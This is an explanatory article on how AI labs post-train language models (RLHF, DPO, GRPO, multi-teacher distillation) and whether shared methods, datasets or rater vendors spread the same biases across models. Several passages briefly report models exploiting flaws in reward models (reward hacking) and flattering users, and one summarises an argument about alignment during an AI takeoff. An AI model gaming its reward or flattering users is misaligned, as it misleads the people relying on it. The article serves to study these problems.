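# Shared post-training methods and human-data suppliers across AI labs, and whether they spread the same biases

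## What is post-training, and where could a shared bias enter?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it uses to predict one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces the base model. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers and acts. The developer shows the model good answers to imitate, asks people which of its answers they prefer, and rewards it for solving problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on post-trained models.

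Competing labs now post-train their models in similar ways. Some reuse the same public datasets, and some buy human judgments from the same vendors. This raises a worry that models from different companies will all flatter the user, write at length and sound more certain than they should. Here, a shared bias means the same systematic error in models from different labs, whatever its cause. Whether post-training causes such a bias depends on what the training does to a model, which is easiest to see with a single prompt.

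### One prompt, from base model to assistant

A base model may not answer a request, because pretraining teaches it to predict text rather than to be helpful. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example to Kahn (2022) in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Given the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old," GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, might well continue with similar requests, such as explaining climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, since a page with one such request often has a list of them.

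OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, whose three steps became the template for the field. The first step, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raters, the people who write, compare or grade answers for training, wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. SFT works the same way as pretraining but uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. It raises the probability of each token in the rater's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After SFT, the model responds to the moon-landing request with an explanation.

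The model can still explain things well or badly, so raters compare its answers. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One reports that the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969 and that astronauts collected samples. The other tells of people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. A rater with a real six-year-old in mind will probably pick the second. The training data then records the choice but not the reason for it, which may have been the short words, the warmth or the happy ending.

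OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 such pairs, over some 33,000 prompts. From these preference data the lab trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

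Here r is the reward for each answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rocket answer scores one point more than the Apollo answer, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores two points more, to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

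This is the most obvious place for a bias to enter. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The reward model that best fits their choices will give the longer answer about 0.2 points more, added to the same score that accuracy and kindness count toward.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO shifts the model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure, from comparisons to this step, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What it maximises is

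average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. In words: earn as much reward as possible, but pay a fine for drifting from the starting point. The weight β sets the fine, so a larger β means weaker pressure from the reward. Without it, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain, a model can slide into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. The fine has a side effect that matters here. It holds the model near whatever pretraining and SFT made of it, so habits from those stages tend to survive.

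Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also listed remaining faults, including long, hedging answers to simple questions.

Labs have since expanded this recipe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. AI judges, which are language models that replace human raters, now supply much of the feedback that once came from people. For mathematics and code, labs use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether an answer matches or a test passes. They often combine these rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Lambert describes human preferences as still in use but evolving slowly, outside the industry's main focus. All these methods need a signal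 that marks one answer as better than another, and a bias in that signal can reach the model.

### What labs can share

Two labs can share a method, such as the Bradley-Terry formula or the KL penalty, or they can share a dataset or the workforce that produces one. Neither kind of sharing proves that their models share an error. The same code produces opposite length biases when one lab's raters prefer brevity and the other's prefer detail. Shared data is better grounds for suspicion because it carries the raters' preferences, but a lab may filter the data, dilute it with other sources or set a high KL penalty (β). Models can also make the same errors when their labs share nothing after pretraining, because they were pretrained on much the same internet text.

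OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. It acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its models follow the preferences of these raters and of the researchers who instructed them, with some influence from customers. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much those preferences depended on the particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data the reward models had seen. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, which was only about 73%.

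So a reward model mostly learns something that its raters have in common. This could be human taste in general, in which case labs would arrive at similar reward models without sharing any raters, and changing vendors would not help. But if it is specific to one pool of contractors working under one set of instructions, sharing the pool matters a lot. OpenAI's experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because every group came from the same pool.

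The claim that shared post-training spreads the same biases depends on three steps. Common methods and data have to produce similar reward signals, those signals have to produce similar behaviour, and that behaviour has to produce failures on the same cases. People tend to overlook the last step. Two models may each give in to a mistaken user one time in ten, and so be equally sycophantic, but give in on different questions. A person who asked both models would then catch most of the errors.

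### Two arguments for expecting sameness

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that the AI systems deployed during a takeoff (the period in which AI becomes very powerful) would probably be much alike, especially in how well their goals matched what people wanted. He expected most organisations to copy or license an existing system, because training a leading system takes far more computing power than running it. Those that trained their own would repeat what had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Labs would also use their first advanced systems to help build later ones, which would then resemble them. If he was right, the systems would either all be safe or all be unsafe, and a fault in the first would probably turn up in the rest.

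OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did train their own models, so the point about imitation matters most for them. The most useful objection to it came from a critic who expected the algorithms to be alike but the fine-tuning data to differ, and who thought that alignment depends heavily on the data. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. He argued that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning just directs it to something it can already do, and that the training that made it general would be similar everywhere. Both were forecasting without measurements. Their disagreement concerns the first step in the chain from shared methods to shared biases, which is whether a common method brings a common reward signal with it.

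*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) makes the other argument and tests it with experiments. It builds on *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which studied algorithmic monoculture, where many employers or lenders screen people with the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* extends the idea to different systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. Its component-sharing hypothesis holds that this sharing increases the number of people whom every system fails.

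To test it, they needed a measure that would not rise just because the models were bad. They divided the observed rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the models' separate failure rates. Say that three models each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If a common cause makes all three fail on the same 5% of cases, and the rest of each model's errors are scattered at random, all three fail together on about 5% of cases, and the ratio is about 50. Each model is still right 90% of the time, so testing them one by one would show no difference. But a majority vote of the three would be wrong on about 5.8% of cases, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent.

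In the data experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained small classifiers on credit records and US census records to predict things like loan risk, employment and health insurance. The models for the different tasks either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. They repeated this with four kinds of classifier, averaging over 25 runs for each setting. Models that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often than models with separate samples, although error rates were nearly identical. There were exceptions, and the difference in shared failures disappeared as the samples grew.

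Two labs that train on the same public preference dataset resemble the shared-sample condition, while two labs that buy separate batches from one vendor, under similar instructions, resemble the separate-sample condition. If the analogy holds, the closing gap between these conditions suggests that, with enough data, it makes little difference whether labs share a dataset or only its source. However, the experiments used small tabular classifiers, and none involved RLHF.

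The experiments on sharing a model gave less consistent results. For images, the researchers built detectors of earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, either from scratch or on top of CLIP, a large pretrained vision model. Contrary to their prediction, the detectors trained from scratch failed together more, perhaps because those detectors had seen only the celebrity photographs and picked up their quirks, while CLIP's broader training protected against that. For text, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks. As predicted, freezing RoBERTa and training only a thin layer on top gave the most homogeneous failures. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged gave failures about as homogeneous as one that changed all of them. So the proportion of parameters that models share is a poor predictor of how much they fail together.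 *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the component-sharing hypothesis, which is fair for the data experiments but overstates the support from the rest.

### What counts as failing together

Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models from the same company share pretraining as well as post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Shared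 errors also make it less useful to combine models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

Independence is a weaker baseline than the arithmetic suggests, because some cases are hard for every model. Suppose that, for the three models that each fail on 10% of cases, half the cases are easy, with a 2% failure rate, and half are hard, with an 18% failure rate. Even if the models have nothing else in common, they will all fail together on 0.29% of cases, almost three times the figure expected under independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess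 agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

They do not conclude that models are independent. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations shrank to noise, but the correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models. In a larger and more varied collection of mostly open models, some clustering remained after the correction, and it matched the models' developers more closely than the questions' topics.

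Correlated errors between models don't by themselves identify the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because every model's error is taken against the same outcome, and an event that surprises one careful forecaster will surprise another. The paper offers three possible explanations for the rest: overlapping training data, RLHF that converges on similar habits, and a common architecture. Only the RLHF explanation is specifically about post-training.

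## How alike are the labs' post-training recipes?

RLHF can explain an error shared across labs only if the labs run similar RLHF, and the published recipes have changed a lot since InstructGPT. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) divides them into four periods. InstructGPT's single pipeline set the pattern in 2022, and the open recipes of 2024 added more stages. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards central. In 2026, many labs began to train specialist models and merge them into one. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers worked together at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that builds open models, so they know some of these recipes first-hand.

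### From one pipeline to repeated rounds

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta kept the parts of InstructGPT's recipe but ran the reinforcement learning over several rounds, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Llama 3 (July 2024) differed more from InstructGPT. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model, had the language model write several answers to every prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answers, and finished with DPO. Meta used the best models from each round in the next.

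Meta used Llama 3's reward model only for rejection sampling, which means keeping only the top-scoring answers. It did not use reinforcement learning in which the model writes answers and gets scored on them as it trains. The reward model's biases can still pass into Llama 3. If the reward model scores long answers higher, more of them become the examples that Llama 3 learns to imitate.

Ai2's Tülu 3 (November 2024) had three post-training stages: SFT on curated prompts, DPO, and then RLVR, a term its paper coined. In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert recalls that Ai2 wanted to beat Llama 3's results but could not grow its organisation to match Meta's. He thinks this is a big reason Tülu 3's recipe was so much simpler than Llama 3's.

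### What DPO optimises, and why leading labs dropped it

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal model scales the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the rocket explanation of the moon landing earns one point more than the Apollo explanation, and β is 0.5. The ideal model's odds of giving the rocket answer over the Apollo answer are then e², or about 7.4, times the starting model's. With β at 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55.

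The equation also works backwards. Given how far a model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, it yields the reward that would justify the move. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where a reward model's score would otherwise go. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B to the same prompt x, the loss to minimise is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)) ] )

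The loss falls as A's probability rises relative to B's, measured against their starting probabilities. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order.

DPO also doesn't require a lab to generate new answers during training. But it has the same target as RLHF, so if one lab uses DPO and another uses PPO on the same pairs with the same β, both are aiming for the same ideal model, including any bias in the pairs. In practice they can end up with different models, because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs while PPO learns from scores on the answers the model writes as it trains.

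Timbers dates DPO's disappearance from the leading recipes to DeepSeek-R1. Most labs moved preferences into the reward for the reinforcement learning stage, but Ai2 kept DPO for Olmo 3 in late 2025. Olmo 3's SFT examples came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Lambert hypothesizes that Ai2 still needed DPO because those examples differ a lot from anything Olmo's base model would write, and imitating them leaves flaws that DPO helps fix. If so, a lab that makes its SFT data with its own models would have fewer such flaws to fix. Lambert still thinks DPO can give a new team gains with few resources.

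Preference pairs originally recorded human raters' choices, but Ai2 made Olmo 3's by pairing the outputs of bigger and smaller models from the same family and treating the bigger model's answer as the better one. DPO on these pairs doesn't directly pass on raters' tastes, although the bigger model may have picked up some in its own training.

Timbers is not convinced that labs dropped preference training for good reasons. Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model, went through three rounds of RLVR, a round of reinforcement learning on software engineering, and then an ordinary RLHF stage. He recalls that NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from that last step, and he suspects that some changes in the field follow fashion more than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient at a time). He also cites Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two Chinese models that both came with a schedule for the sampling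 temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are during training. One team found that the temperature must start high and fall, and the other found the opposite.

If Timbers is right, a recipe's popularity is weak evidence that it is the best one. The amount of human preference left in a model may then depend on habit as much as on tests, and could rise again.

### Merging specialists, step by step

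The 2026 recipes respond to a problem that arises when a lab mixes mathematics, coding and tool use in one reinforcement learning run, where gains in one area start to reduce performance in another. Training a specialist for each area avoids this conflict and lets separate teams work in parallel, but combining the specialists into one model is difficult. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) combined them by fine-tuning on text from six specialists and then running GRPO on a mixture of tasks.

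In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi proposed a different merging method, which it named multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi first trained its base model with general SFT on millions of examples, with answers written by Xiaomi's own specialised checkpoints (saved versions of a model). It then trained teachers for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.

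In the last stage a student model, which starts from the SFT checkpoint, answers a prompt in its own words. Software routes the answer to the teacher for that subject. The teacher writes nothing. It computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose, and each token earns

log( π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) )

If the student gave a word a 40% chance and the mathematics teacher would have given it 80%, the word's score is log 2, about +0.69, and the word becomes more likely. If the student wrote a wrong digit with 50% confidence and the teacher would have given it 5%, the digit's score is about −2.3. The score is zero where the two agree. This feedback is far denser than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives one number for a whole answer. By default, Xiaomi also adds a weighted reward for the outcome, such as whether the final answer is correct.

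Over many answers, this procedure reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, known as "reverse" KL. This measure penalises the student for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write, but hardly at all for leaving out some things the teacher might write. The student therefore concentrates on the teacher's most confident choices. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents this as an advantage for passing on skills. The same property should also pass on the teacher's strongest verbal habits, although the report does not test that.

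The report also explains that the student has to write its own answers because only imitating its teachers' finished work wouldn't train it to recover from the situations its own mistakes lead to.

Xiaomi's results are good but uneven. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the student rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above its teacher's 93.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it rose from 42.5% to 45.4%, about a third of the way to the teacher's 51.7%. The student's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. These results don't fully support Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's peak performance in every domain.

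Whether MOPD can spread biases between labs depends mostly on where the teachers come from. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), they are usually same-size checkpoints of the student's own base model, each trained further in one subject. NVIDIA found, in a passage Lambert reads on the podcast, that teachers from substantially different training pipelines do not combine well. MOPD therefore spreads habits within a lab, and it cannot carry a bias from one company to another unless a teacher already has it, for example from a rater pool that both companies use.

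### The 2026 reports side by side

Several labs adopted MOPD within months, with their own variations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses more than ten teachers and compares the student with them over the entire vocabulary at each position, because DeepSeek found that scoring only the chosen token made training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) scores only the chosen token and turns off all other rewards during the merge. NVIDIA redesigned its pipeline around MOPD for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and kept it for one of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a coding model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to just two experts, one for reasoning and tool use and one for alignment. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describe other methods.

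| Report | Main stages after pretraining | Specialists | How the lab merges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, January | SFT, specialist training, merge | Six domains | MOPD, plus outcome rewards |
| *Kimi K2.5*, January | Text-only SFT, joint text and image RL | None reported | None reported |
| GLM-5, February, as described by Interconnects and Hugging Face | SFT, then RL for reasoning, for agentic tasks and for general use | None; stages run in sequence | On-policy distillation from its own earlier checkpoints |
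| *DeepSeek-V4*, April | SFT and GRPO for each specialist, merge | More than ten | MOPD over the full vocabulary |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June | SFT, RLVR, specialist training, merge | More than ten | MOPD in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June, from Microsoft AI | RL for each specialist, merge, light final RL | Three | SFT on the specialists' written answers |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, July | Specialist training, merge | Five | MOPD |
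| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, July | Specialist training, merge | Twelve | MOPD over the full vocabulary |
| *Motif 3*, August | SFT, specialist training, merge | Seven | MOPD on chosen tokens only |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, October, from *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | RL, merge | Four named | MOPD in two stages |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November | Specialist training, merge | Two | MOPD over the full vocabulary |

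Eight of the eleven labs in the table use MOPD. The table includes only labs that describe their methods, and labs with a fashionable method have more reason to do so, so the sample is not random. Even so, MOPD went from appearing in one report to being a common choice in under a year.

The exceptions vary. Microsoft trained specialists but merged them the older way, by collecting their reasoning and answers and fine-tuning a fresh model on the text. Lambert and Timbers call this a sensible, conservative choice for a new team. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention MOPD, though the company may still have used it. GLM-5's developers trained one skill after another, then used earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover abilities that had weakened along the way.

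It is unclear whether the merging method changes the result much. DeepSeek and the KAT-Coder team argue that MOPD avoids the losses from averaging the specialists' weights. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites experiments in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text matched MOPD and merging weights recovered most of the gains. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which weight merging, reinforcement learning on mixed tasks and MOPD all started from the same experts. The three methods' average scores were within 1.4 points of one another, though their scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 8.6 points.

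Two labs could both report using MOPD and still get students that resemble their teachers to quite different degrees, because the details of the method can affect how much carries over. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a refined version of MOPD recovered 97.0% of the gains of six specialists in text and images, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

### What a similar outline can hide

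None of these benchmark comparisons measured flattery, length or overconfidence. These depend more on the rewards used to train the specialists than on how a lab merges them, and the reports differ on those rewards.

MiMo-V2-Flash and MAI-Thinking-1 have the most similar descriptions in the table, but their training feedback differed. Both recipes trained specialists and then merged them, and each included a specialist for safety or helpfulness. Xiaomi rewarded helpfulness and safety with an AI judge that checked answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers. Microsoft combined an AI judge with automatic checks and a reward model trained only on human preferences from several vendors. Microsoft's model is therefore more exposed to any bias that human raters have and AI judges lack, while Xiaomi's has less to offset any bias in its AI judge. Microsoft AI found that rubric-based AI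 feedback pushed answers to become longer and more heavily styled, and it used the reward model and automatic length limits to counter this.

Proportions are just as easy to misread. In Microsoft's merging data, helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because answers to mathematics and coding problems are much longer. Microsoft found that it should balance the data by examples rather than tokens, and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA gave its alignment teacher a 30% share in a mix of four teachers. This figure is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 33%, because the reports describe the two mixtures in different terms and the teachers had different training.

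Another hidden difference between recipes is the KL penalty, which helps preserve a model's earlier habits. Lambert notes in *Q&A 3* that DeepSeek-R1's published objective includes the penalty, while the report on Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, doesn't mention one. Leaving the penalty out is equivalent to setting its weight, β, to zero. Lambert broadly accepts the usual argument for doing so, that a verifiable reward is the real goal and is therefore hard to over-optimise. That argument doesn't apply to a reward model trained on human preferences, which is only a proxy for what people want.

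### How far the open reports stand for closed labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or technical report with most major models, mainly to present tests of capability and safety. These documents tend to name training methods and types of data without giving quantities. In its card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that the training data include material from users and human trainers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists human feedback, training on written principles and training for chosen character traits. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with the model itself assisting in the process. An outsider cannot learn from these three documents how many specialist models a lab trained, if any, how it merged them, which vendors supplied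 the preferences, or how much weight those preferences had.

Google reveals somewhat more about Gemma, its family of open models. According to the Gemma 3 report, as quoted by Hugging Face, post-training relied on distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher. This is the classic use of distillation, where a large model is used to train a small one, and we can learn little from it about how Google trains the large model.

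Lambert thinks Tülu 3's simple recipe was probably close in outcome to what the leading labs were doing in 2024, but that its three stages no longer represent how they build reasoning models that use tools. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA work at a much larger scale than Ai2, so their newer reports narrow the gap between published recipes and the leading labs' practice. These reports are good evidence about which methods work at that scale, and closed labs can read them too. It would be surprising if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had never tried merging specialists.

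But the reports are poor evidence about which method a given closed lab chose. Xiaomi's report had been out for months when Microsoft published its own, and Microsoft still merged its specialists differently. The reports are even worse evidence about training data. Microsoft trained its model's style and honesty partly on conversations from its consumer Copilot product, filtered to remove personal information. A company with a popular chatbot has many such conversations, which its rivals cannot buy from a vendor or download. The habits those users reward could make its model less like the others, even if every stage of the recipe were the same.

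## Why did GRPO and verifiable rewards spread after DeepSeek-R1?

Several of the recipes above use GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, for at least one stage. DeepSeek introduced this reinforcement learning method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics. GRPO became widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO and verifiable rewards. GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate, though people often treat them as a package. The reward determines which answers count as good, and GRPO uses the scores to update the model. A lab can therefore adopt GRPO without adopting another lab's criteria for a good answer.

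### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Suppose the model in training gets a maths problem. It writes a group of answers, say eight, and a checker gives each one a reward: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

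If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training also discourages the good steps in a failed solution.

The update works token by token. Let w be the token's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO tries to increase

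min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds w between the two limits. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token in a correct answer gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong answer gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. This stops one batch of answers from changing the model too much. GRPO averages the result over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers in the group, and subtracts β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

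PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses the same clip but gets its advantages from a second network, the value model. At each token, this network predicts how much reward the answer will earn, and the token's advantage depends on whether the result is better or worse than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory. The reward is also hard to predict, because the answer is scored only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a model reasoning at length often revises its early steps, which makes early predictions even less reliable. GRPO replaces these predictions with the group's average reward.

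If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared rewards that should differ in how often this happens. They trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. One reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, while two others also gave partial credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, even when they scored the final models by exact match.

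A second reward can also determine the advantages by itself when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, as *EFRame* (2025) explains. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for being short. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

### What DeepSeek did with R1-Zero and R1

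In the original GRPO experiments, a trained reward model scored the answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used two kinds of rules instead. One checked the answer by comparing it with a reference or running code against tests. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs, and because retraining a reward model took a lot of computing power.

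R1-Zero started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. These results showed that a base model could learn to reason from rewards based mostly on whether its final answers were correct.

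R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of solutions, rewritten by raters and DeepSeek-V3 in a conversational style.
2. GRPO with the rules, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on the best outputs of the second stage, mixed with other data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
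4. GRPO with the rules and with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The last stage of training raised R1's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test only from 78.1% to 79.8%. But it raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, from 75.6% to 92.3%. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 judged using ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from matching what AI judges favor. To limit two known problems, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths across the dataset, and used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

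DeepSeek-R1 made verifiable rewards famous, but much of its manner still came from preference training. Its first-person reasoning was also a product decision. DeepSeek wrote that users find "I" more engaging, and acknowledged that this style may lead them to place unwarranted trust in the model. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the same split across the field, with RLHF still dominant for alignment and verifiable rewards improving reasoning.

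### Who had the idea first

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024, but kept the details of its training secret. Ai2 introduced the name RLVR with Tülu 3 in November, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month as R1. Jayadas and colleagues describe o1 and R1 as independent systems. Because several teams arrived at similar methods within five months, a lab's use of verifiable rewards is weak evidence that it copied another lab.

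A lab's use of GRPO is better evidence of copying, because GRPO has one documented source. In its list of contributions, DeepSeek credits one researcher, Junxiao Song, with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics.

### Who adopted GRPO, and why

DeepSeek kept using GRPO. Interconnects lists it as early as DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), and the V3.2 and V4 recipes described above still include it. Outside DeepSeek, SWE-RL used GRPO to train a model to repair software, with a reward based on comparing the model's patches with the real ones. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* covered SWE-RL in March 2025, the same month that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a GRPO variant called DAPO. The Chinese company MiniMax followed in June with CISPO, and Alibaba's Qwen team in July with GSPO, which it used to train its latest Qwen3 models.

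By late 2026, GRPO was a standard baseline. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared their method with GRPO and attributed GRPO's lower scores to groups of answers that all received the same reward. Like the recipe reports, this record covers only those who publish, here mostly Chinese companies and academic groups.

The simplest reason for the spread is that GRPO needs less hardware than PPO. Jayadas and colleagues estimate that removing PPO's value model roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training. Better results are a weaker reason. When DeepSeek compared GRPO and PPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at the default value of one setting, λ, but nearly caught up once DeepSeek tuned it. GRPO's advantages were less tuning and less hardware, which probably matter most to small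 teams.

The published recipe got people started but was not enough to reproduce R1-Zero's results. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-32B scored only 30% on AIME 2024 when trained with plain GRPO, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. The paper suggests that DeepSeek left out important details. Its release included 17,000 maths problems and code built on the open library verl, which gave others a working system to start from. Software support seems to have constrained researchers more than their choice of algorithm did. Jayadas and colleagues, for example, moved from verl to NVIDIA's NeMo-RL because verl didn't support their model, but they could use GRPO in both.

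Open weights also helped because most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were unusually easy to improve. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B five mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% when they entered only the question, but 0.0% when they wrapped the question in R1's prompt template. A training run that starts with the template can therefore show a large gain by restoring an ability the model already had. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite evidence that this model improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gains credited to GRPO may therefore have come from Qwen's pretraining.

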